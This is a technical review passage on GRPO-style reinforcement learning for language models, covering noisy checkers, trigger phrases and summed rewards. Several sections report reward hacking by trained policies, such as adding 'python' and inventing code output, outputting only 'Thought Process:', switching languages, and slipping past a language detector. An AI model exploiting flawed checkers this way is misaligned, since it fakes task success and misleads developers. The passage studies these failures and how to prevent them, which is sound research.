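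Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, which compares common training techniques on math problems of different difficulty, using models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Removing the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and effective when rewards were highly concentrated, as on easy problems where nearly every response is correct. They tested this on a version that normalizes over the batch, so the result is only indirect evidence about dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. Overall, they recommend subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, as the group-mean variant of REINFORCE++ does.

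## False positives and false negatives in pass-or-fail rewards

Much of the evidence on dividing by the standard deviation comes from tasks where a checker, usually a program, marks each answer right or wrong. Checkers also make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

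When the reward is 0 or 1, every error flips it to the other value. The false positive rate, FP, is the probability that a wrong answer gets a 1, and the false negative rate, FN, is the probability that a correct answer gets a 0. Random flips slow learning without changing its direction, but flips that the policy can learn to trigger can ruin training at the same error rate.

### How random flips shrink the gradient

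El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that a flip depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on anything else about the response. A wrong answer then scores FP on average and a correct one scores $1-\mathrm{FN}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid r^*] = \mathrm{FP} + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}.$$

($J$ is the usual symbol for this quantity, and has nothing to do with the training objective.) The constant FP is a prompt offset, which the group mean removes. If the policy solves the prompt with probability $p$, the expected Dr.GRPO update in a large group is

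$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r-\mathbb{E}[\hat r])\,s\big] = J\,\mathbb{E}[r^*s] = J\,\nabla p.$$

Random flips therefore multiply the Dr.GRPO gradient by $1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$. The response-dependent part of the error is $-(\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN})\,r^*$, which lowers the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones. Because this error is a negative multiple of the true reward, it can shrink or reverse the update but cannot otherwise change its direction.

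GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which the flips change. The checker passes a share $\tilde p = \mathrm{FP}+Jp$ of the responses, so the standard deviation is $\tilde\sigma=\sqrt{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}$ instead of the clean $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Compared with GRPO on correct rewards, the gradient shrinks by

$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}.$$

With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, $J$ is 0.7. At a success rate of 5%, the checker passes 13.5% of responses. This raises the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.218 to 0.342, so $\alpha = 0.7\times0.218/0.342=0.45$.

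| True success rate | Share of gradient kept, Dr.GRPO | Share of gradient kept, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.36 |

These flips don't change the direction of each prompt's update under either method, but under GRPO they change the prompts' relative weights. With correct rewards, GRPO gives a prompt with 5% success 2.3 times the weight of one with 50% success, but with these flips the ratio falls to 1.5. The flips therefore reduce the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation gives to very hard and very easy prompts.

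The factor $\alpha$ is also the correlation between the noisy and the true reward, so it also affects Dr.GRPO. If gradient norms are unrelated to rewards, estimating a prompt's gradient to a given relative precision takes about $1/\alpha^2$ times as many responses with noisy rewards as with correct ones. That is twice as many at a success rate of 50% and five times as many at 5%. Rescaling the advantages cannot reduce the number of responses needed.

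### Slower learning or a worse policy

If FP and FN add up to more than 1, $J$ is negative and training makes correct answers less likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in which a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO to write Python programs while the unit tests' pass-or-fail results were flipped at random. The experiment used groups of eight, no KL penalty and five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

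| FP | FN | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In the two settings with $J=0.3$, false positives do more harm than false negatives, as the formula for $\alpha$ predicts for hard problems. At a success rate of 12.8%, GRPO keeps 52% of its gradient when all the errors are false negatives and only 23% when they are all false positives, because there are many more wrong answers than right ones to flip. On problems that the policy nearly always solves, false negatives do more harm. Rad and colleagues also prove that a policy close to perfect improves faster if there are no false negatives.

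In their theory, training with any positive $J$ eventually reaches the same policy as training with correct rewards, and noise changes only how long this takes. This no longer holds with a KL penalty, because the flips shrink the reward but not the penalty, and training settles on a worse policy. For example, suppose the reference policy solves a prompt 20% of the time and the penalty weight is 0.25. The best policy for reward minus penalty then solves it 93% of the time with correct rewards, but 80% with $J=0.7$. Multiplying the penalty weight by 0.7 would restore the 93%. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO, in which the success rate also settles at a strictly lower value.

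Sampling more responses per prompt may not close the gap either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes GRPO runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with randomly flipped rewards and different group sizes. The loss of accuracy persisted even with many more responses. These runs only partly test Rad and colleagues' prediction, which concerns longer training. Larger groups make each update less noisy, but the average update stays just as small.

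### Why GRPO cancels the obvious correction

If the flip rates are known, a simple formula makes the reward correct on average:

$$r^{c} = \frac{\hat r-\mathrm{FP}}{1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}}.$$

With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.286 for a pass and −0.143 for a fail. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is $0.8\times1.286-0.2\times0.143=1$, and a wrong answer's average is 0. El Mansouri and colleagues took this correction from earlier work on classifiers trained with wrong labels.

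The correction restores the expected gradient exactly in Dr.GRPO but has no effect in GRPO. It subtracts one constant from the reward and divides the result by another, and GRPO cancels both steps when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. GRPO also cancels any other correction of the form $a\hat r+b$ with positive $a$.

To get around this, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation of the scores with an estimate of what it would have been without flips. The variance of the noisy scores splits into a clean part and a part due to flips:

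$$\tilde\sigma^2 = J^2\,p(1-p) + p\,\mathrm{FN}(1-\mathrm{FN}) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FP}(1-\mathrm{FP}).$$

At a 5% success rate and the same flip rates, the flips account for 80% of the variance. The algorithm estimates $p$ from the group's mean corrected reward, subtracts the variance due to flips, and divides the corrected advantages by the square root of the remaining variance.

This works on average, but a small group gives only a rough estimate. With FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.3, the estimated variance is negative for a group of eight with a single pass. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive constant, and dividing by its square root could make the advantages very large.

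### Tests of the correction

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct rewards at random while training two small models on GSM8K with Dr.GRPO. With correct rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.33% accuracy and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.69%.

| FP / FN | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.15 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
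| 0.1 / 0.2 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.2 / 0.3 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3 / 0.4 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.4 / 0.5 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

The correction helped in every case, and also in all six comparisons on a harder set of problems with models of up to 4 billion parameters. In Dr.GRPO, with one pair of flip rates for all prompts, subtracting the group mean cancels the subtraction of FP, so only the division by $J$ remains. The paper's objective has no clipping, so this is the same as training without the correction, with the learning rate multiplied by $1/J$ and the KL penalty weight multiplied by $J$.

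The Llama results suggest that this change in settings has an effect of its own. With light noise, corrected training beat training on correct rewards by about 5 points. Correcting errors cannot work better than having none, so the original learning rate was probably too low for this model, or the penalty too strong. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest instead that the correction acts as regularization. Gupta and Joshi add that the lack of clipping may have exaggerated the damage from noise, since restoring clipping in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

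The second set of tests used two real reward models, with each score converted to a pass or a fail. To estimate the flip rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems and made wrong answers by altering the numbers in half of the correct answers. AceMath-7B-RM had an FP of 0.02 and an FN of 0.39, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an FP of 0.22 and an FN of 0.32.

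| Policy and algorithm | Reward model | Uncorrected | Mean corrected | Mean and spread corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr.GRPO | AceMath | 52.52 | 59.21 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr.GRPO | Llama 8B | 63.98 | 68.50 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr.GRPO | AceMath | 70.90 | 73.20 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr.GRPO | Llama 8B | 72.61 | 74.88 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | AceMath | 72.37 | 73.13 | 75.18 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | Llama 8B | 76.47 | 72.82 | 79.12 |

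In the last row, correcting the mean alone lowered GRPO's accuracy by 3.65 points. By El Mansouri and colleagues' own argument, this correction leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant in the divisor. The drop is therefore more likely to be chance variation between runs, although they take it as confirmation that GRPO needs both corrections. Because the drop is larger than the gains of 2.65 and 2.81 points from the full correction, the evidence for correcting GRPO is weaker than it appears in the table.

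On programming problems, the reward model passed 53% of the wrong answers. Correction raised Qwen's accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% and Llama's from 8.55% to 8.68%.

However, a reward model's errors are not random flips and probably depend on how the response is written. The gains show that dividing by an estimated $J$ can help even with such errors, but they don't show that the flip model describes them.

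### One pass among wrong answers

Suppose the policy cannot solve a prompt, and the checker wrongly passes one of its eight answers. With correct rewards, every advantage would be zero. With this error, Dr.GRPO gives the false positive an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven answers −0.125 each. GRPO gives the false positive +2.65, the highest advantage possible in a group of eight, and the others −0.38 each.

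With an FP of 0.1, 57% of the groups for such a prompt contain at least one false positive. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting update. If $k$ of $G$ responses pass, the GRPO update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the responses that passed and failed. The first factor is 0.33 for one pass in eight and 0.5 for four. But a single response's gradient is typically longer than an average of four, and if the gradients are unrelated, this exactly makes up the difference. GRPO then takes as large a step because of one false positive as it does for a group with four real successes.

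These steps cancel on average if the false positives fall on wrong answers at random. The policy may still become committed to a wrong answer that happened to pass early, as in the bandit with the low baseline. Real successes are also difficult to tell apart from false ones on hard prompts. With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, only 30% of the answers that pass are correct at a success rate of 5%, and only 7% are correct at a success rate of 1%.

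Some methods, such as MaxRL, are even more exposed to false positives. Budianu and Bejar point out in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* that MaxRL gives a false positive the largest possible weight when it is the only success in its group. MaxRL weights successes by $(G-k)/k$, where $k$ is the number of successes among $G$ responses, so that weight is 7 in a group of eight.

### S-GRPO: trusting lopsided groups less

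*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen et al., 2025) proposes S-GRPO, which reduces the influence of such groups. The paper addresses checkers that test only the final answer and so reward flawed reasoning that happens to end in the right number. It models this error as a reward flip with the same probability $q$ for correct and wrong responses.

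If a share $\bar r$ of the group passes, the estimated true share is

$$t = \frac{\bar r-q}{1-2q},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. S-GRPO multiplies every advantage in the group by a weight $w$, chosen to bring the observed advantages $a$ as close as possible to the true ones $a^*$. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(wa-a^*)^2\big] = w^2-2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,a^*)+1.$$

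It is smallest when $w$ equals the covariance, which works out as

$$w^* = (1-2q)\,\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}.$$

| Passes in a group of eight | Weight if $q=0.10$ | Weight if $q=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 |

At $q=0.15$, S-GRPO ignores a group with a single pass, whether that pass is a false positive or a real success, because the assumed flips alone would produce more than one pass on average.

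The weight $w^*$ is the same factor $\alpha$, the correlation between noisy and true rewards. Flips already shrink GRPO's average update by a factor of $\alpha$. S-GRPO multiplies the update by $\alpha$ again, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues' correction divides it by $\alpha$. For a prompt with 5% success and flip rates of 0.1, S-GRPO halves GRPO's advantages and the correction doubles them. The correction is meant to make the average update right, but unreliable prompts then add more noise. S-GRPO reduces that noise, but its average update on those prompts is too small. Neither method changes the relative advantages within a group.

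Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3 | 7.6 | 9.8 |

They ran Dr.GRPO themselves only for the 1.5B model and took its other two results from earlier publications, so the comparison with GRPO is better controlled. All the results they produced themselves are averages over each run's three best checkpoints. The best value of $q$ was 0.10 for the 7B model and 0.15 for the 1.5B model, and the main results use those values. Someone applying the method to a new model would have to find the value by trial.

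They also flipped rewards at random. With 10% of rewards flipped, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. With 20% flipped, GRPO made no visible progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. Since $J$ is still 0.6 at a 20% flip rate, the theory predicts slow learning rather than failure, and 100 steps may be too few to tell the two apart.

### When a phrase triggers the error

These results all assume that the chance of a flip depends only on whether the response is correct. Suppose instead that a checker passes any answer containing a certain phrase. For one prompt, 2% of the policy's responses are correct, 5% are wrong but contain the phrase, and 93% are wrong without it. The false positive rate is 5.1% and there are no false negatives, so the flip model predicts learning at 95% of the normal speed.

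The responses with the phrase have the same advantage as the correct ones, but the policy samples them two and a half times as often. If each of the three kinds of response has its own logit and the policy follows the exact gradient, the share of correct answers rises from 2% to about 7%, then falls back to 2% by the time 99% of all responses pass. Because there is only one prompt, dividing by the standard deviation changes how fast this happens but not the path. If correct answers had been more common than the phrase at the start, they would have come to dominate instead.

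Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where the true answer is always known, and built different errors into the checker. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo3-7B answered 16.2%, at the same sampling temperature.

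| Checker error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, FP 0.5 | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, FN 0.5 | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors on half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while errors tied to one trigger word left it unable to do the task. The results were qualitatively similar with Dr.GRPO, so changing the divisor did not prevent the damage. They also held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

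The two words led to different results because the models answered differently when they used each one. With "Certainly", the models put the word before a normal calculation, and accuracy stopped rising once nearly every response passed. With "python", they wrote code that nobody ran and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain a trigger.

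They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers. Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage made accuracy collapse. For example, "reason step by" initially appeared in 12.8% of responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and its true reward ended at 0.02. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but initially appeared in only 5.9% of responses. Training on real successes made it even rarer, and the true reward reached 0.89. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually spread even if they were rare at first, and accuracy then leveled off too low.

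The average error rate before training was therefore a poor predictor of the results. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses that the checker accepted by keeping only those on one side of the true value. This lowered the initial false positive rate but led to worse results.

Whether the error occurs every time matters more. When "python" earned a false pass only half of the time, the policy did not exploit it and learned almost normally. A wrong answer with the trigger then scores 0.5 on average, so its advantage becomes negative once the policy passes more than half of the time by other means. When the trigger earned a false pass 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

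False negatives did less harm because the policy can learn to avoid them. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo instead got around the rule by inserting repeated English words that confused the language detector.

### Errors in real checkers

Real checkers often make systematic errors. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Gupta and Joshi rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms and recorded which ones mathematics checkers rejected. Four common checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle.

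Errors also cluster by prompt. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measures the correlation between errors within groups of responses, which Gupta and Joshi give as 0.53 for groups of eight, though differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of it. Clustering undermines a correction based on average rates, even if the errors are random within each prompt. Suppose FN is 0 on half of the prompts and 0.4 on the other half. Dr.GRPO keeps 100% of its gradient on the first half and 60% on the second. Correcting with the average rate of 0.2 changes these to 125% and 75%, so the imbalance remains.

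Not every systematic false positive leads to reward hacking. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. The policy apparently found no general way to write wrong programs that pass. Language model judges are easier to exploit. In another study, a judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

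According to Gupta and Joshi, neither El Mansouri and colleagues' correction nor a similar one has been tested against errors that the policy can exploit. The theory gives little reason to expect either to work. In the example with the phrase, an estimate made before training would put FP at 5.1%, and the correction would multiply every advantage by 1.05, including those of the responses with the phrase, so the policy would learn the phrase slightly faster. The similar correction also failed in a test where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates.

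Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step prevented most of the damage from "Certainly" and from accepting near-misses. With "python", training still collapsed unless they used the perfect checker at every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with a correct answer.

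## Several reward signals added together

Training often sums several rewards, such as a reward model's score for quality and rule-based rewards for format, length or safety. Some of these are much easier than others to earn without doing the task well. The algorithm computes advantages from the sum, so each reward influences the policy according to how much it varies within a group, which may have little relation to its importance.

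### What a sum does to its parts

Suppose each response gets $K$ rewards. Write $r_{ik}$ for reward $k$ of response $i$, $\bar r_k$ for the group mean of that reward, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the total. GRPO's advantage is then

$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting the means removes the prompt offset from every component. All components share one divisor, so the division leaves their relative sizes unchanged. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in a large group the correlation between component $k$ and the advantage is

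$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k,A)=\frac{\sigma_k^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the component's own standard deviation. This is also the component's correlation with the total. Multiplying it by $\sigma_k/\sigma$ gives the component's share of the variance of the advantages, and the shares add up to 1. If two components are uncorrelated and one has five times the spread of the other, its share is 25 times as large.

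Suppose four answers each get an accurate quality score between 0 and 1, and a format score that counts bullet points and is unrelated to quality.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Format | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Mean subtracted | −0.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| Then divided | −0.18 | 1.40 | −1.40 | 0.18 |
| Each reward standardized, then added | 0.89 | 1.79 | −1.79 | −0.89 |

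The two scores are uncorrelated, and the format score has five times the spread. The advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with the format score and 0.20 with the quality score. Training on the sum makes the best answer less likely and the worst one more likely. If answers with more bullet points tended to be worse, with a correlation of −0.8 between the two scores, the correlation between quality and the advantage would be −0.71.

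Dr.GRPO gives the same proportions within the group, and Ichihara and colleagues derive the same formula for it. Adding the rewards makes the format score dominate, and the later division only changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

### Standardizing each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. In the last row of the table, the best answer now has a positive advantage and the worst a negative one. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, here 0.71, whatever its original scale.

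Equal influence is not always desirable. If the format scores in the example were 100 times smaller, the plain sum would follow quality almost exactly, but standardizing would give the same last row as before. Standardizing therefore strengthens a flawed reward that varies too little to do harm in the plain sum. It also cancels any weights already applied to the rewards, so the developer has to apply them after standardizing. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can cause problems when some reward models are less reliable than others.

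The first test of MO-GRPO was a bandit with 50 actions and three noisy rewards, with noise standard deviations of 10, about 1.4 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found better actions faster than GRPO and Dr.GRPO. However, all three rewards rank the actions identically on average, so the policy never has to give up one reward to gain another. The test shows that standardizing each reward keeps a noisy one from overwhelming a precise one, which is a different problem from reward hacking.

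The translation tests do show reward hacking. One reward used the BLEURT metric to measure accuracy against a reference translation, and the other measured how easy the text was to read. The table shows the results for English to Japanese with Llama-3.2-3B. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred by judge |
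|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr.GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO taught the policy to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually to answer in simple English instead of Japanese. Readability scores varied two to three times as much as accuracy scores, or slightly more, depending on the type of text. MO-GRPO also had the highest judge rating in the other four combinations of model and language, although GRPO still improved on the untrained model in three of them.

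Dr.GRPO drifted less than GRPO here, probably because of the KL penalty. The readability scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the rewards larger relative to the penalty. For English to Chinese, Ichihara and colleagues used a different readability score with a standard deviation of about 1, and the division made little difference. With Llama, 68.7% of outputs after GRPO and 70.7% after Dr.GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

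Repairing the faulty reward worked almost as well as standardizing. When the readability score included a large penalty for text that was not Chinese, non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% under both GRPO and Dr.GRPO and to 0.6% under MO-GRPO. The judge's preference rates were close, at 71.5% for GRPO, 69.6% for Dr.GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Standardizing each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated beforehand from older translation data, also prevented reward hacking. A sensible relative scale may therefore be enough, without recomputing the divisor for every group.

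The instruction-following test combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for staying within 10% of a reference answer's length. With Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. Dr.GRPO moved both scores further, to 6.24 and 0.34. MO-GRPO barely changed them, ending at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when two rewards conflict, but it could equally mean that the policy learned very little. No independent judge rated the answers.

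### When the division rescued a small reward

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also standardizes each reward within its group before adding, then normalizes the sum over the batch. The paper argues that standardizing only the sum, as GRPO does, loses information. Suppose two responses can each earn two rewards of 1. GRPO gives them the same pair of advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better response earned both rewards in the second case. GDPO's advantages are twice as large in the second case as in the first.

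This was tested by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with four responses per prompt. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 compared the tool calls with the right ones. An extra set of runs used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows results on a separate tool-calling benchmark, averaged over five runs per method.

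| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

An average of 0% means the model failed to learn the format in all five runs without the division. It learned the correctness reward well, scoring higher on it during training than under ordinary GRPO and about as high as under GDPO.

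Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but the ranges of the two rewards suggest a more specific cause. In a group where all four responses get the same correctness reward and two have the right format, subtracting only the mean gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. In a group where the format is the same and two responses score 3 for correctness while the other two score −3, it gives +3 and −3. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns both sets into +1 and −1. Without that division, groups that differ only in format have a sixth of the influence of groups that differ only in correctness, and the model may settle on correct tool calls in the wrong structure before it learns the format. Giving the format reward a larger weight would test this explanation, but the experiments did not include such a run.

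This result shows that dropping the division is not always better. In the DARLING experiments, dropping it mostly helped, probably because small differences in score were often errors. In the tool-calling task, the small differences came from a reliable check of something the developers wanted. GRPO enlarges both kinds of difference equally, so whether the division helps depends on which differences remain when every response in a group gets the same score on the largest reward.

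### When every attempt fails

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied a case in which the remaining differences were easy to exploit. The policy was an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where it could take up to 50 steps. Success earned 10 and failure 0. Because success was rare at first, Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. With $\Phi_t$ for the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, between 0 and 1, the added reward was

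$$\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),\qquad \lambda=0.1.$$

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0)$, which is at most 0.1. This looks harmless compared with a reward of 10 for success.

Now suppose that all four attempts at a task fail. They all receive the same task reward, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves only the small differences in the prediction reward. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges these differences to a standard deviation of 1 and cancels the weight $\lambda$, so a weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 0.1. The cancellation is exact only if all of the variation comes from the prediction reward. In these experiments, a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions also contributed.

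Wang's implementation strengthened the enlargement because it computed the mean and standard deviation over every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values. Advantages in failed groups reached 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation. Runs with $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 had peak advantages of 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three ended with a success rate of 1% or less.

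The next table compares four runs of Qwen3-4B. The first column of results averages the last six checks during training, and the second comes from a separate test on 140 games.

| Reward | Advantage | End of training | 140 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Mean and division | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Task and prediction | Mean and division | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Task and prediction | Mean only | 51.6% | 52.9% |
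| Task only | Mean only | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Dropping the division prevented the collapse, but the agent still did at least as well without the prediction reward. The same happened on WebShop, a simulated online store. The success rate there was 60.4% with the task reward alone, 1.0% with the prediction reward added, and 59.4% with the prediction reward added and the division dropped.

In replays, a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and usually repeated its previous action. Its predictions were perfect and it made almost no invalid moves, but it completed no tasks. As the agent seeks out predictable situations, it succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures and the prediction reward determines more of the updates. The share of all-failure groups rose to 100% in two runs where Wang recorded it.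 One collapsed agent did not recover after 50 more steps with mean-only advantages.

RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PPO do not divide advantages by the standard deviation of a single group, and none of them collapsed with the prediction reward, which supports the diagnosis. With that reward, RLOO reached 40.6%, REINFORCE++ 48.4% and PPO 37.5%. Without it, RLOO reached 44.8% and REINFORCE++ 55.2%. Keeping the division but leaving all-fail groups out of the update gave 39.6%.

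Standardizing the prediction reward separately, as GDPO does, and capping its contribution at 0.1 also avoided the collapse, but success on the 140 games was lower than in matching runs without the prediction reward (27.9% and 32.1% for two random seeds, compared with 42.9% and 40.7%). Separate standardization still enlarges the prediction reward when its real differences have almost disappeared.

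Wang also replaced the prediction scores with random values of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent did not become stuck, because no behavior could reliably earn the reward. As with the faulty checkers, an error that the policy could learn to trigger did more damage than a random one. Most comparisons use a single run, and all use one family of models. The pooling over steps also probably makes the effect larger than it would be for single responses.

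### When the easier reward wins

In the runs with mean-only advantages, the task reward was so much larger than the prediction reward that the sum still favored completing tasks. Sometimes the sum itself favors the wrong behavior. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyze this with a primary reward for correctness and an auxiliary reward for something easier, such as brevity. Each is 0 or 1. For a single prompt, the policy chooses among three actions:

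- The null action earns neither reward.
- The shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary reward as well with probability $\eta$.
- The careful action earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns only the primary reward with probability $\rho$, or nothing.

If the two rewards are simply added, the average total for the shortcut exceeds that for the careful action by

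$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the careful action is correct 91% of the time and has an average total reward of 1.01. The shortcut is correct only 10% of the time, but its average total is 1.10.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates, which leave out the randomness of sampling, bring the probability of the shortcut to 1 from any starting policy. The theorem covers every rule for combining the rewards that treats them alike, gives more for one success than for none, and never gives less for an additional success. The proof works because a response's normalized advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the shortcut, which has the higher expected reward, also has the higher expected advantage.

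The same result holds for Dr.GRPO and for the exact policy gradient, which has no sampling noise. Following the exact gradient increases the average total reward, which is highest for the shortcut. A better baseline can only make the policy follow that gradient more precisely, so no baseline can correct the failure, which comes from the objective.

The proof does not cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO gives different advantages to a response that earns only the primary reward and one that earns only the auxiliary reward. In a simulation with $\eta=0.1$, $\rho=0.9$ and groups of eight, it moved to the shortcut faster than GRPO. With $\eta=0.2$, it kept the careful action when it started from the same policy, but moved to the shortcut when it started from another one.

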